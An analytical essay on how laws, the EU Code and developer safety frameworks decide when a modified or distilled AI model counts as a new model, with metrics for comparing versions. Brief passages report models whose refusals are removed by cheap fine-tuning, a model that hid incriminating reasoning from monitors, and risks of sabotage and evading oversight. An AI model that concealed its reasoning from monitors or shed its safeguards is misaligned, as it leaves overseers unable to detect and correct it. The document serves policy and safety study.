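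*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP at around $100 million. At that price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. Many useful students would still have cost too little to be covered, including the 20-billion-parameter student from the EU example, which would have cost only about $240,000 to train. Unlike the EU, New York would not have counted the compute the teacher used to generate the student's training text, because the definition of compute cost covered only the "final training run".

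The rule also defined "knowledge distillation" narrowly, as supervised learning that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This would have excluded a student model as large as its teacher, and might have excluded one that learned only the teacher's skill in chemistry. The teacher also had to qualify through its own training compute, so the rule did not cover a model distilled from another student.

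The final text, like California's law, doesn't mention distillation, and a student trained from scratch counts only if its own training passes 10²⁶ operations. But if the developer starts the student from a cut-down copy of the teacher's weights, the teacher is arguably the earlier foundation model whose compute belongs in the total. Two students that behave alike could therefore have different legal status because their developers initialised them differently.

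Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a passage from the terms on which Hochul approved the original bill. The passage concerns incidents involving a frontier model that an unaffiliated third party has modified. It still refers to the modified model as a "frontier model" and implies that the original developer might report on it. The amended act doesn't include this wording, so the passage is only weak evidence of how New York would treat a modified copy.

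### The fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047

California's legislature tried a more detailed scheme in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) would have defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created another covered model. The person who did the fine-tuning would have become its developer, whether or not they had trained the original.

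For the smallest covered model, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is 30 percent of the original compute, close to the EU's one-third threshold for outsiders. But the law set a fixed amount, which would have been only 3 percent for a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A state agency could have changed that amount from 2027.

Below that amount, a modified copy was meant to count as a "covered model derivative". The category also included exact copies, copies modified other than by fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. A slightly modified copy was therefore still linked to the original model and its developer. No current American law makes that link as explicit.

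Under the bill, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A $1,000 fine-tune that removed a model's refusals fell below that threshold, and the clause on other changes excluded fine-tuning, so neither clause made the copy a derivative. This gap looks like a drafting mistake. A court could have closed it by holding that the copy was itself a covered model because it was still a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

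Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, he asked whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all or on a system's actual risks.

| Law | Who modifies | What the law measures | What the derivative becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | The developer; the position of outsiders is unclear | Total compute, including later training, against 10²⁶ operations | A frontier model if the total passes the threshold; a new report only if the developer deploys a "substantially modified version" |
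| RAISE Act as first signed | Anyone who distils a frontier model | Cost of the student's final training run, against $5 million | A frontier model above that cost |
| SB 1047 (vetoed), fine-tunes | Anyone | Compute and cost of the fine-tuning, against 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | A new covered model above both; otherwise, apart from the gap for cheap fine-tunes, a covered model derivative |
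| SB 1047 (vetoed), other changes | Anyone | Nothing | A covered model derivative |

### The fine-tuning loophole

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before SB 53 existed, and one of their main targets was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

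Suppose a developer has Model A, which is exempt because it was trained with only 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and wants a stronger model. If it trains Model B from scratch with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it has to report. It could instead train Model A on general-purpose text with another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and call this fine-tuning. The resulting model has had as much training as Model B would have, but neither run passes the threshold. If regulators look at each run separately, the developer doesn't have to report. In another version of this workaround, even the total stays under the threshold, and the resulting model is still about as capable as Model B.

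SB 1047 would have left this gap open, because its fine-tuning rule applied only to models that were already covered. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act close the first version of the gap by adding the compute from the two runs together, but they leave the second version open.

Pistillo and Villalobos think that making the threshold cumulative, the simplest remedy, would cover too many models. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training, and at the end of 2024 Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15 percent of the original compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

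They get this figure from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss (its error in predicting text) falls as training compute grows. They take loss to be proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. Since chance variation in the loss is about 1 percent, they treat a 2 percent fall as the smallest change that clearly shows improvement. The compute needed for such a fall is

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original,

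an increase of 14.4 percent, which they round up to 15.

The calculation is sound for more training of the same general kind, which is the disguised retraining the paper aims to catch. It is much less useful for deciding whether a fine-tune behaves differently. A 15 percent rule would miss three families of models in the paper's charts, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva, whose test scores rose after fine-tuning that used under 10 percent of the original compute. It would also miss a method the paper cites that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent.

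One of their examples doesn't follow from the rule either. They write that models developed with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10²⁶, but 15 percent more training takes such a model only to about 1.7 × 10²⁵. A model would have to start at about 8.7 × 10²⁵ to reach the threshold with that much extra training.

SB 53 takes the cumulative approach they rejected, but their worry about small fine-tuners seems to apply less to it. Someone who adapts a frontier model on a modest budget hasn't personally used 10²⁶ operations, so on the more natural reading of the law, that person is not a frontier developer.

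Distillation creates a similar loophole. A developer can train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student below the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos propose regulating the student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, which is close to New York's original rule without the $5 million minimum. Their alternative is to lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, on the assumption that distillation can reduce compute by that much. This assumption is shaky because it rests partly on how much smaller students are than their teachers, and a smaller student may also be less capable. At equal performance, their chart shows a saving of 60 percent, which would justify lowering the threshold only by a factor of 2.5. A rule based on the teacher avoids having to estimate the saving, but regulators would have to know about unreleased teachers.

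They identify a third gap, model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained weights to an existing model and then trains the larger network. They estimate that this saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train a model of that size from scratch. SB 53 would probably count the compute from both the original run and the expansion. It would still not cover an expanded model that used less than 10²⁶ operations in total but matches a model trained from scratch with more than that.

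### Two modifications of 20 percent

These rules differ in how they count a modification made in several steps. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later modifies it twice, each time using 20 percent of the original compute, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the cumulative total, which is 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP after the first modification and 1.12 × 10²⁶ after the second, so the model becomes a frontier model partway through the second.

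The addition doesn't help when the starting point is Heron 2, which is already a frontier model. The developer must judge whether each release is "substantially modified", and neither statute specifies whether to compare the second release with the first or with the original. A company that always compared a release with the one before could change a model greatly in small steps and never publish a new report. Comparing each release with the last version that had a full report would prevent this, and a company can write that rule into its framework.

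Under SB 1047, each of the two 20 percent modifications of Heron 2 would have used 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the 3 × 10²⁵ needed for a new covered model, but together they would have used 4.8 × 10²⁵. The bill had no rule for adding up the compute of successive fine-tunes. A developer could plausibly have claimed that it still had only a derivative after the second modification, because the definition of a new covered model referred to fine-tuning "a covered model", and by then the developer was fine-tuning a derivative. But the bill's reference to a copy that "has been fine-tuned" with a given quantity of compute could also be read to include all the fine-tuning done so far.

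In the EU, splitting 40 percent more training into two steps of 20 percent makes no difference for the original developer, because all its later work belongs to one model. For an outsider, each step alone is below the one-third threshold, but the two together are above it. The numerical test compares "the modification" with the original model, so the outcome depends on whether the Commission treats the two steps as one modification. It would have good reason to do so if one company planned both. If two unrelated companies each make one of the modifications, neither crosses the threshold by its own work, even though the final model has had 40 percent more training than the original.

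The 15 percent proposal would count both steps here, since each exceeds 15 percent alone, and would also count two steps of 10 percent.

### Other triggers a law could use

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) use "downstream developers" to mean those who modify other companies' models, including those who add scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools or work through a task) without changing any weights. These developers can increase risk, sometimes by accident, by making a model more capable or weakening its safety features. Because they range from individuals to large corporations, the paper suggests that any direct regulation should cover only some of them, ideally those likely to increase risk to an unacceptable level. It is difficult to find a trigger that identifies those developers.

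Compute is the easiest criterion to check, since a modifier knows roughly how much it will use before starting. It works best when added capability comes from a lot of extra training, and it misses fine-tunes that remove refusals using little compute.

A law could instead cover anyone who fine-tunes a model on certain types of data, such as virology papers or working cyberattacks. This would catch small but dangerous projects. But legislators would have to define the sensitive categories, and regulators would mostly have to rely on modifiers to describe their own data. Such a law would also miss harm from fine-tuning on harmless data. Williams and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety even when the user doesn't intend it.

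Measured gains in capability are closer to what legislators care about, but a modifier has to run tests before it knows whether the law applies to it. An individual or a small company may not be able to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. The result also depends on which tests the modifier chooses and how hard it tries to make the model perform well. And a model that no longer refuses harmful requests may score the same as before on a test of knowledge, while being far more likely to use that knowledge to help a criminal.

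Inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer a request, can substitute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can be worth about 100 times more training compute. A threshold on inference compute would therefore capture improvements that the training total does not reflect. But inference compute varies between requests, and a user can often raise it by changing a setting, so the same weights could move in and out of regulation within hours. It is more useful to record inference compute with test results than to count models by it.

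A rule could apply only to people who publish modified weights or offer them to many users. Release is easy to observe, and Williams and colleagues note that the risks from modification may be greater when a model's weights are public. But publication does not show how much a model has changed. The rule would burden a hobbyist who shares a harmless translation model and miss a criminal group that fine-tunes a public model and keeps the result to itself.

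Combining triggers would help, for instance by covering only modifiers who both publish weights and train on sensitive data, though each added condition gives modifiers another way to avoid the rule. Williams and colleagues expect regulators will need to make the original developers reduce the risks from downstream modification, and recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers. They would reserve targeted duties for downstream developers who can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

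## Capability cutoffs in developers' safety frameworks and the EU Code of Practice

Several frontier developers have included some form of capability cutoff in their published safety frameworks. Under such a rule, a model gets its own record or a fresh assessment once its measured capability passes a set level or has risen by a set amount. Measured capability is an awkward trigger for a law that covers small companies, but frontier developers have testing teams that can measure it in their own models.

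Suppose Heron's developer fully assesses the March version, which solves 40 percent of the tasks in an automated hacking test, and decides that a rise of 10 percentage points will require a new record. In May a checkpoint scores 45 percent and shares the March record. In July another scores 52 percent, which is 12 points above the March version, so the developer opens a new record, does a full assessment, and uses the July version as the baseline from then on. If it had compared the July version with the May one, it would have found a rise of only 7 points and would not have opened a new record.

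The developer can also apply the rule to a forecast. If it expects the next stage of training to add 15 points, it can plan the assessment before that stage begins. Other cutoffs use a fixed level, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. A model that crosses that level needs stronger protection no matter how small its latest improvement was.

### Effective compute and the early triggers

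The first published cutoffs measured the gap between models in effective compute, which is roughly the compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an older, fixed training method:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

An efficiency of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute as the old one for the same result. In a footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup".

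To estimate the figure, a developer can train several smaller models with the old method, fit a curve of loss against compute, and find the point on the curve that matches the new model's loss. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, as Pistillo and Villalobos assumed, then

ratio of effective compute = (old loss ÷ new loss)^(1/0.15).

A fourfold rise in effective compute then corresponds to a 19 percent fall in loss. A 1 percent error in measuring the loss changes the estimate of effective compute by about 7 percent, so the method is precise enough for a fourfold cutoff.

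Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 required testing whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the model evaluation organisation METR, lists the timing and frequency of evaluations among the features such policies share.

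These triggers would have worked differently for Heron. Suppose the last fully assessed model had an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose also that Heron's training, which used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was twice as efficient, so its final effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Early trigger | Fall in loss it corresponds to | When Heron's developer would test during the run | Finished Heron compared with the last tested checkpoint |
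| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2× | 10% | After a sixth, a third and two thirds of the run | 1.5× |
| Anthropic, 4× | 19% | After a third | 3× |
| Google DeepMind, 6× | 24% | Halfway | 2× |

The compute trigger alone would not have required any of the three companies to test the finished model again, even though Anthropic's last tested checkpoint would have had only a third of the finished model's effective compute. Anthropic tried to allow for this with a safety buffer. It aimed to design its tests to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, which is more than the fourfold gap between tests.

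Effective compute is a poor measure of gains from post-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or laboratory planning without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so the gains may not appear in the loss curve. Companies therefore used calendar time as a rough substitute. Version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the fourfold trigger but allowed six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements to accumulate before a full assessment. Anthropic explained that it had no better way to measure these improvements.

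A calendar trigger can fall behind when progress accelerates. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, it quadruples about every seven and a half months. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and quadruples in under four months, well before a six-month interval ends.

### Rules in the 2026 frameworks

Anthropic has since dropped the numbers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's earlier policies set capability levels with required protections and committed it to pause if it could not provide them in time. The third version replaced much of this in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. It may analyse similar models together, rather than assess each named model separately, if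 it justifies the grouping.

Between those reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it publicly deploys a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The policy doesn't quantify "significantly", and a system card counts as a public analysis. If each slightly better model gets a card that discusses these risks, that model raises the baseline for the next one, and a long series of small improvements may never trigger the extra analysis. The regular Risk Reports partly close this gap because they must cover every public model.

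Anthropic uses a different test for internal models. A Risk Report must include an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report, either from high-stakes misalignment (such as sabotaging important work) or from automated research. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. If such a model goes beyond everything already analysed in public, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, even if staff started using the model earlier. The internal test doesn't include chemical or biological weapons, so the report could leave out a helpful-only version that would be dangerous mainly if criminals used it.

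OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses fixed capability levels. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" when it creates a new route. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. A model with High cyber capability also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. The framework covers both new and updated deployments, and its examples include incremental updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

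OpenAI says it wants tests it can repeat often because advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and because it releases improved models more frequently. These changes probably made its old compute trigger less useful. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but there is no sign that it had published a replacement by early December.

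A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It says OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed. The document doesn't define "substantially modified", a phrase SB 53 leaves large developers to interpret, and these two events are the closest it comes to a definition. It covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise from models getting around oversight.

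Google DeepMind's third framework, published in September 2025, also relies on judgement. The company assesses the first external release of a new frontier model, and later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. It extends its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. All three companies therefore pay more attention to internal models when the danger comes from what the model itself might do than when it comes from a thief or a malicious employee.

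### OpenAI's reviews between stages

A company can also require a new review when more people or systems gain access to a model, even if its capability hasn't changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

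The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as intended) to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. Some of these tests replay records of employees' past sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. OpenAI also installs the same filters as in the public version to prevent cyber and biological misuse.

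Employees can then use the model with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code, which the company regards as a large change in risk. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, has outsiders test the most capable models, and reviews alerts from staff use to check whether the underlying model's behaviour has changed. It has held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

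Under reviews of this kind, a single unchanged file may need two reviews before public release. A model that stays in research, however, may become much stronger without facing a review for wider access. OpenAI has started to address this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper describes complete safety cases as something OpenAI is still working towards.

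If the company keeps training Heron while employees use it, the file it releases will differ from the one that passed the staff review, and someone has to decide whether the earlier results still apply.

### Trigger points and model reports in the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Because EU guidelines treat a developer's later versions of a model as the same legal model, the Code's Safety and Security chapter mostly covers when to retest that model and update its report.

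Developers that sign the Code must choose and justify the trigger points for lighter tests during a model's life. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists possible criteria: time, training compute, development milestones, user access, inference compute and affordances (what the model can do in its environment, such as use tools). Heron's developer might test it every two months, after each post-training stage, and before giving it internet access.

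The lighter tests can be fully automated. If the results are worrying, the developer must widen the assessment or repeat the full process of identifying, analysing and reducing systemic risks. The developer must also complete the full process before first putting the model on the market. It must do so again if its reasons for accepting the risks will soon no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into other systems changes substantially.

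The results go into a Model Report for the AI Office. The developer must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools, more inference compute, serious incidents, and new evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the developer deliberately changes a model that is already on the market, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before making the changed version available there.

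For its most capable models, a developer must also update the report at least every six months. OpenAI's own framework lists three exceptions: the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

That last exception lets a developer reuse an earlier assessment. It first needs a safe reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process and whose risks still appear acceptable. It must also know the reference model well, which it normally does if it built the model itself. The new model is similarly safe or safer, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

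- The developer has no reasonable grounds to expect materially different ways for the risk to arise.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant, up-to-date lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

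A quantised copy of Heron with the same filters and nearly identical scores would probably qualify. A helpful-only version would have similar scores but fail the third condition because its safety training is different. A coding fine-tune might qualify for biological risk but not for cyber risk. A model that qualifies for every risk is exempt from several duties, including outside evaluation and the six-monthly update.

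The Code's transparency chapter includes a documentation form with fields for a model's name, version and release date. The developer lists the publicly available versions that the form covers, so one form can cover several versions and can omit unreleased checkpoints. If the model is a modification of one already on the market, the developer also gives the original's name and version. To show that a model is authentic, the developer can give a hash of the weights if it distributes them, or a web address if it runs the model as a service. The address is weaker evidence because the developer can change the weights without changing the address.

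### What system cards show about the tested versions

System cards vary in how precisely they identify what the company tested. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says when a result does not come from the final snapshots, so readers can at least tell that some results come from models the public never used.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the scores originally published for older models came from the versions tested at launch, while the comparison scores in the new card may come from later versions. "GPT-5.6 Sol" can therefore refer to different weights in two cards. If Sol's score is higher in the newer card, readers can't tell from the name alone whether the model improved or the test changed.

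The setup around the model also varies between tests. OpenAI ran one set of harmful-request tests on Astra without its system-level safeguards, but kept the relevant protections in place when it tested how Astra behaves with teenagers. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. It also added results from updated alignment tests. If a registry recorded only the weights, its users could not tell why the scores had changed.

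The card also shows why one number is seldom enough to call a model safer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged Sol. But Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which makes monitoring harder. For a risk that depends on monitoring, OpenAI could not easily call Astra "similarly safe or safer" than Sol just because it behaved better.

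OpenAI's cards don't follow product names closely either. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, despite its new version number, while GPT-6 Cyber has its own card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and Sol. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the High level for AI self-improvement and Sol has not, so the two models need separate capability ratings despite sharing a card.

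OpenAI sometimes runs separate tests when only a model's setting differs. GPT-5.5 Pro uses a setting with extra parallel compute. According to passages of the GPT-5.5 card quoted on the website 4o4-ai.pages.dev, OpenAI tests Pro separately "in certain cases", when the setting could materially affect the risks or the safeguards. Otherwise it mostly relies on results for the ordinary version.

### Testing a model to find out whether to test it

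Capability cutoffs may seem circular, because a developer has to evaluate a checkpoint to learn whether it has improved enough to need evaluating. A developer that skips the evaluation may miss a dangerous jump in capability, but the cutoff saves no work if the full evaluation is run every time. OpenAI's rule about distilled models with unexpectedly large gains has this problem, since finding such gains requires testing for them.

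A developer can avoid part of the problem by logging every checkpoint automatically and using the cutoff only to decide which ones get a full assessment. It still needs a low-effort way to make that decision.

Forecasts can help before a run starts, because a developer can estimate the effective compute it plans to use, but they are much less reliable for specific skills. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that evaluations over the previous few days had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still unreleased. A forecast could have helped OpenAI anticipate progress, but probably not predict which week Astra would reach the threshold.

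Cheap automated tests come closer to solving the problem, provided that the developer allows for error. Suppose Heron's hacking test has 400 independent tasks. Chance gives the difference between two scores a standard error of about 3.5 points. To have a 95 percent chance of catching a true rise of 10 points, the developer must act on any measured rise above

10 − (1.645 × 3.5) ≈ 4.2 points.

Under this rule the May checkpoint, which rose 5 points, would have needed a full assessment after all. So would about 11 percent of checkpoints that hadn't improved. With 1,600 tasks the standard error would halve, the trigger would rise to about 7 points, and false alarms would become very rare. A larger automated test would probably cost much less than repeated expert reviews.

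Adding more tasks doesn't help if testers fail to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on capability, since users may later find better prompts or tools. Yet it also uses automated tests to conclude that a model has not reached a new level. These positions are consistent only if the score that clears a model is below the score that would show real danger. The Code therefore requires safety margins to cover weak testing, capabilities that appear later, and safeguards that people get around.

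Astra is an example of a margin working fairly well. OpenAI strengthened its protections in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, then gathered more evidence. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. Waiting for that conclusion would have delayed the protections by more than three weeks. Such caution means some models will get strict treatment they turn out not to need, which is easier to accept for a few major versions than for hundreds of checkpoints.

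The circularity objection is therefore weaker than it looks for gains in capability, because the developer can use a quick test with a generous margin to decide which checkpoints need more attention. But no margin on the hacking test would reliably lead to a separate record for Heron's helpful-only version, because removing refusals may not raise the score. The developer needs another rule for that version, such as creating a new record whenever the safety training differs.

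## Measuring whether a modified model behaves like a different one

A developer that wants to reuse Heron's test results for a later version needs to know how differently the two versions behave. According to the Joint Research Centre study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, the developer can either test both versions and measure the difference directly, or estimate it from facts about the modification, such as how much compute it used. Direct testing is slower but doesn't require guessing what the training did. The study describes two ways to test directly, one based on broad abilities and the other on answers to individual questions.

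### Comparing capability profiles

A capability profile is a short list of scores for broad abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues use four abilities: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They take these from a companion study, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025).

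The scores come from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which contains 16,108 test questions from 20 public benchmarks, each rated for how much it demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). To score Heron on reasoning, the developer groups the questions by how much reasoning they demand, from 0 to 5, and fits a curve to Heron's success rate at each level. Heron's score is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains. A score of 4 means Heron succeeds about half the time on questions that demand level-4 reasoning and lower levels of everything else.

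The developer then needs a single number for the gap between two profiles. One option is the L1 distance, which adds up the differences and ignores their signs:

L1 = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|.

Another measure is the L∞ distance, which is the largest single difference. Suppose Heron's profile is (4.0, 3.5, 3.8, 4.2) and an update changes it to (4.1, 3.5, 4.6, 4.2). The first ability has risen by 0.1 and the third by 0.8, so the L1 distance is 0.9 and the L∞ distance is 0.8.

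Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer L1 because it counts changes in every ability and adds up over successive modifications. If a second update raises the first ability by another 0.5, the L1 distance from the original becomes 1.4, the sum of the two steps (0.9 and 0.5), while the L∞ distance stays at 0.8. L1 adds up this way as long as later updates don't undo earlier ones. If they do, the distance from the original shrinks, as it should, because the model has moved back towards its old behaviour.

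L1 is less suitable for spotting danger because it gives four gains of 0.2 the same distance as one gain of 0.8, though the single large gain seems more likely to take a model past a capability cutoff. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that L∞ is useful for checking that no single ability has changed too much. A developer can calculate both distances from the same scores, but should also record whether each score rose or fell, because both distances treat a lost ability like a gained one.

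Random error also inflates the L1 distance, because absolute differences can't cancel out. If each score had an independent standard error of 0.1, two rounds of testing on the same model would produce profiles about 0.45 apart on average, so a threshold of 0.5 would be nearly useless.

The profile may also fail to show a real gain if both versions of Heron succeed more than half the time even on the hardest questions, because their scores then depend on extrapolating the curve beyond the data. Burden and colleagues designed their method to stay relevant for only about two years.

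A bigger gap for a registry is that the profile, like the hacking test, doesn't measure what a model is willing to do, so it could miss the change in Heron's helpful-only version. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's propensities, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding a propensity profile but leave this for future work.

### Comparing individual answers

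The study's other direct measure is CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares the two models question by question on multiple-choice tests, using the probability that each model gives to every option.

The observed agreement is the chance that both models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. For one question, this is

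p₁(A) × p₂(A) + p₁(B) × p₂(B) + …,

and the developer averages the result over all the questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so CAPA subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally good:

chance agreement = m₁ × m₂ + (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂) ÷ (number of options − 1).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on right answers. The second covers agreement on wrong ones, assuming that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly. If the number of options varies, the developer averages 1 ÷ (options − 1) over the questions. Finally,

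CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose each question on a test has four options and both versions of Heron answer 80 percent of the questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is about 0.28, so the versions agree only a little more than unrelated models would. If the observed agreement is 0.95, CAPA is about 0.86.

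The correction matters because chance agreement depends strongly on accuracy. On the same test, it would be about 0.81 for two models that average 90 percent accuracy, but only 0.33 for two that average 50 percent. CAPA also improves on an older measure, error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, so two models that always give different wrong answers would be a perfect match.

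CAPA reaches 1 only if both models put all their probability on the same options, so a model that spreads its probability across several options scores below 1 even against an exact copy of itself. In an extreme case, a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on every question and splits the rest evenly among the other options. Its observed agreement with an exact copy is 0.653, the same as chance, so its CAPA is zero. A developer checking whether a modified model still behaves like the original should therefore calculate the original's CAPA with itself first, and compare the modified version's CAPA to that figure instead of to 1.

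Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend using the probabilities of the option labels ("A", "B"), rescaled to sum to 1. If the probabilities aren't available, the developer can give each model's chosen answer a probability of 1, which solves the self-agreement problem but loses information about confidence. For questions without fixed options, Goel and colleagues suggest assuming that two models never give the same wrong answer by chance, but they did not test this version. Many of the tests that matter most for safety, such as long hacking tasks, have no fixed options.

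Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. If that continues, a fixed CAPA threshold will become easier to meet, even for models from different companies.

### When the two measures disagree

Neither measure can replace the other. Suppose two versions of Heron each succeed on 80 percent of the questions at every level of difficulty, but which questions one gets right is unrelated to which the other gets right. Their capability profiles are identical, so the L1 distance is zero, but their CAPA is also about zero, which suggests two unrelated models.

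Two versions can also look similar when one is much better at the hardest questions. Suppose a four-option test has 900 ordinary questions and 100 very hard ones. Both versions give the same answers to all the ordinary questions and get 800 of them right. On the hard questions, the old version gets 30 right, and the new one gets those and another 50. They give the same wrong answers to the other 20. The versions agree on 95 percent of the test, and their CAPA is about 0.81 if each puts all its probability on its chosen answer, so they look closely related by that measure. But success on the hard questions has risen from 30 to 80 percent, which could be a large jump in the capability profile and is the kind of change a safety team wants to notice.

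Plain accuracy can hide even more differences between models. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both score 60 percent, the share of questions that both get right can be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. The minimum is 20 percent because the two sets of correct answers add up to 120 percent of the test, so at least 20 percent must overlap.

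Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for deciding whether a general-purpose model has become a new one. The AI Act defines such models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and measuring how often the original and modified models agree on individual questions would require either a narrow test or an impractically large set of tests. Capability profiles have also helped predict performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and regulators could reuse the scores to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.

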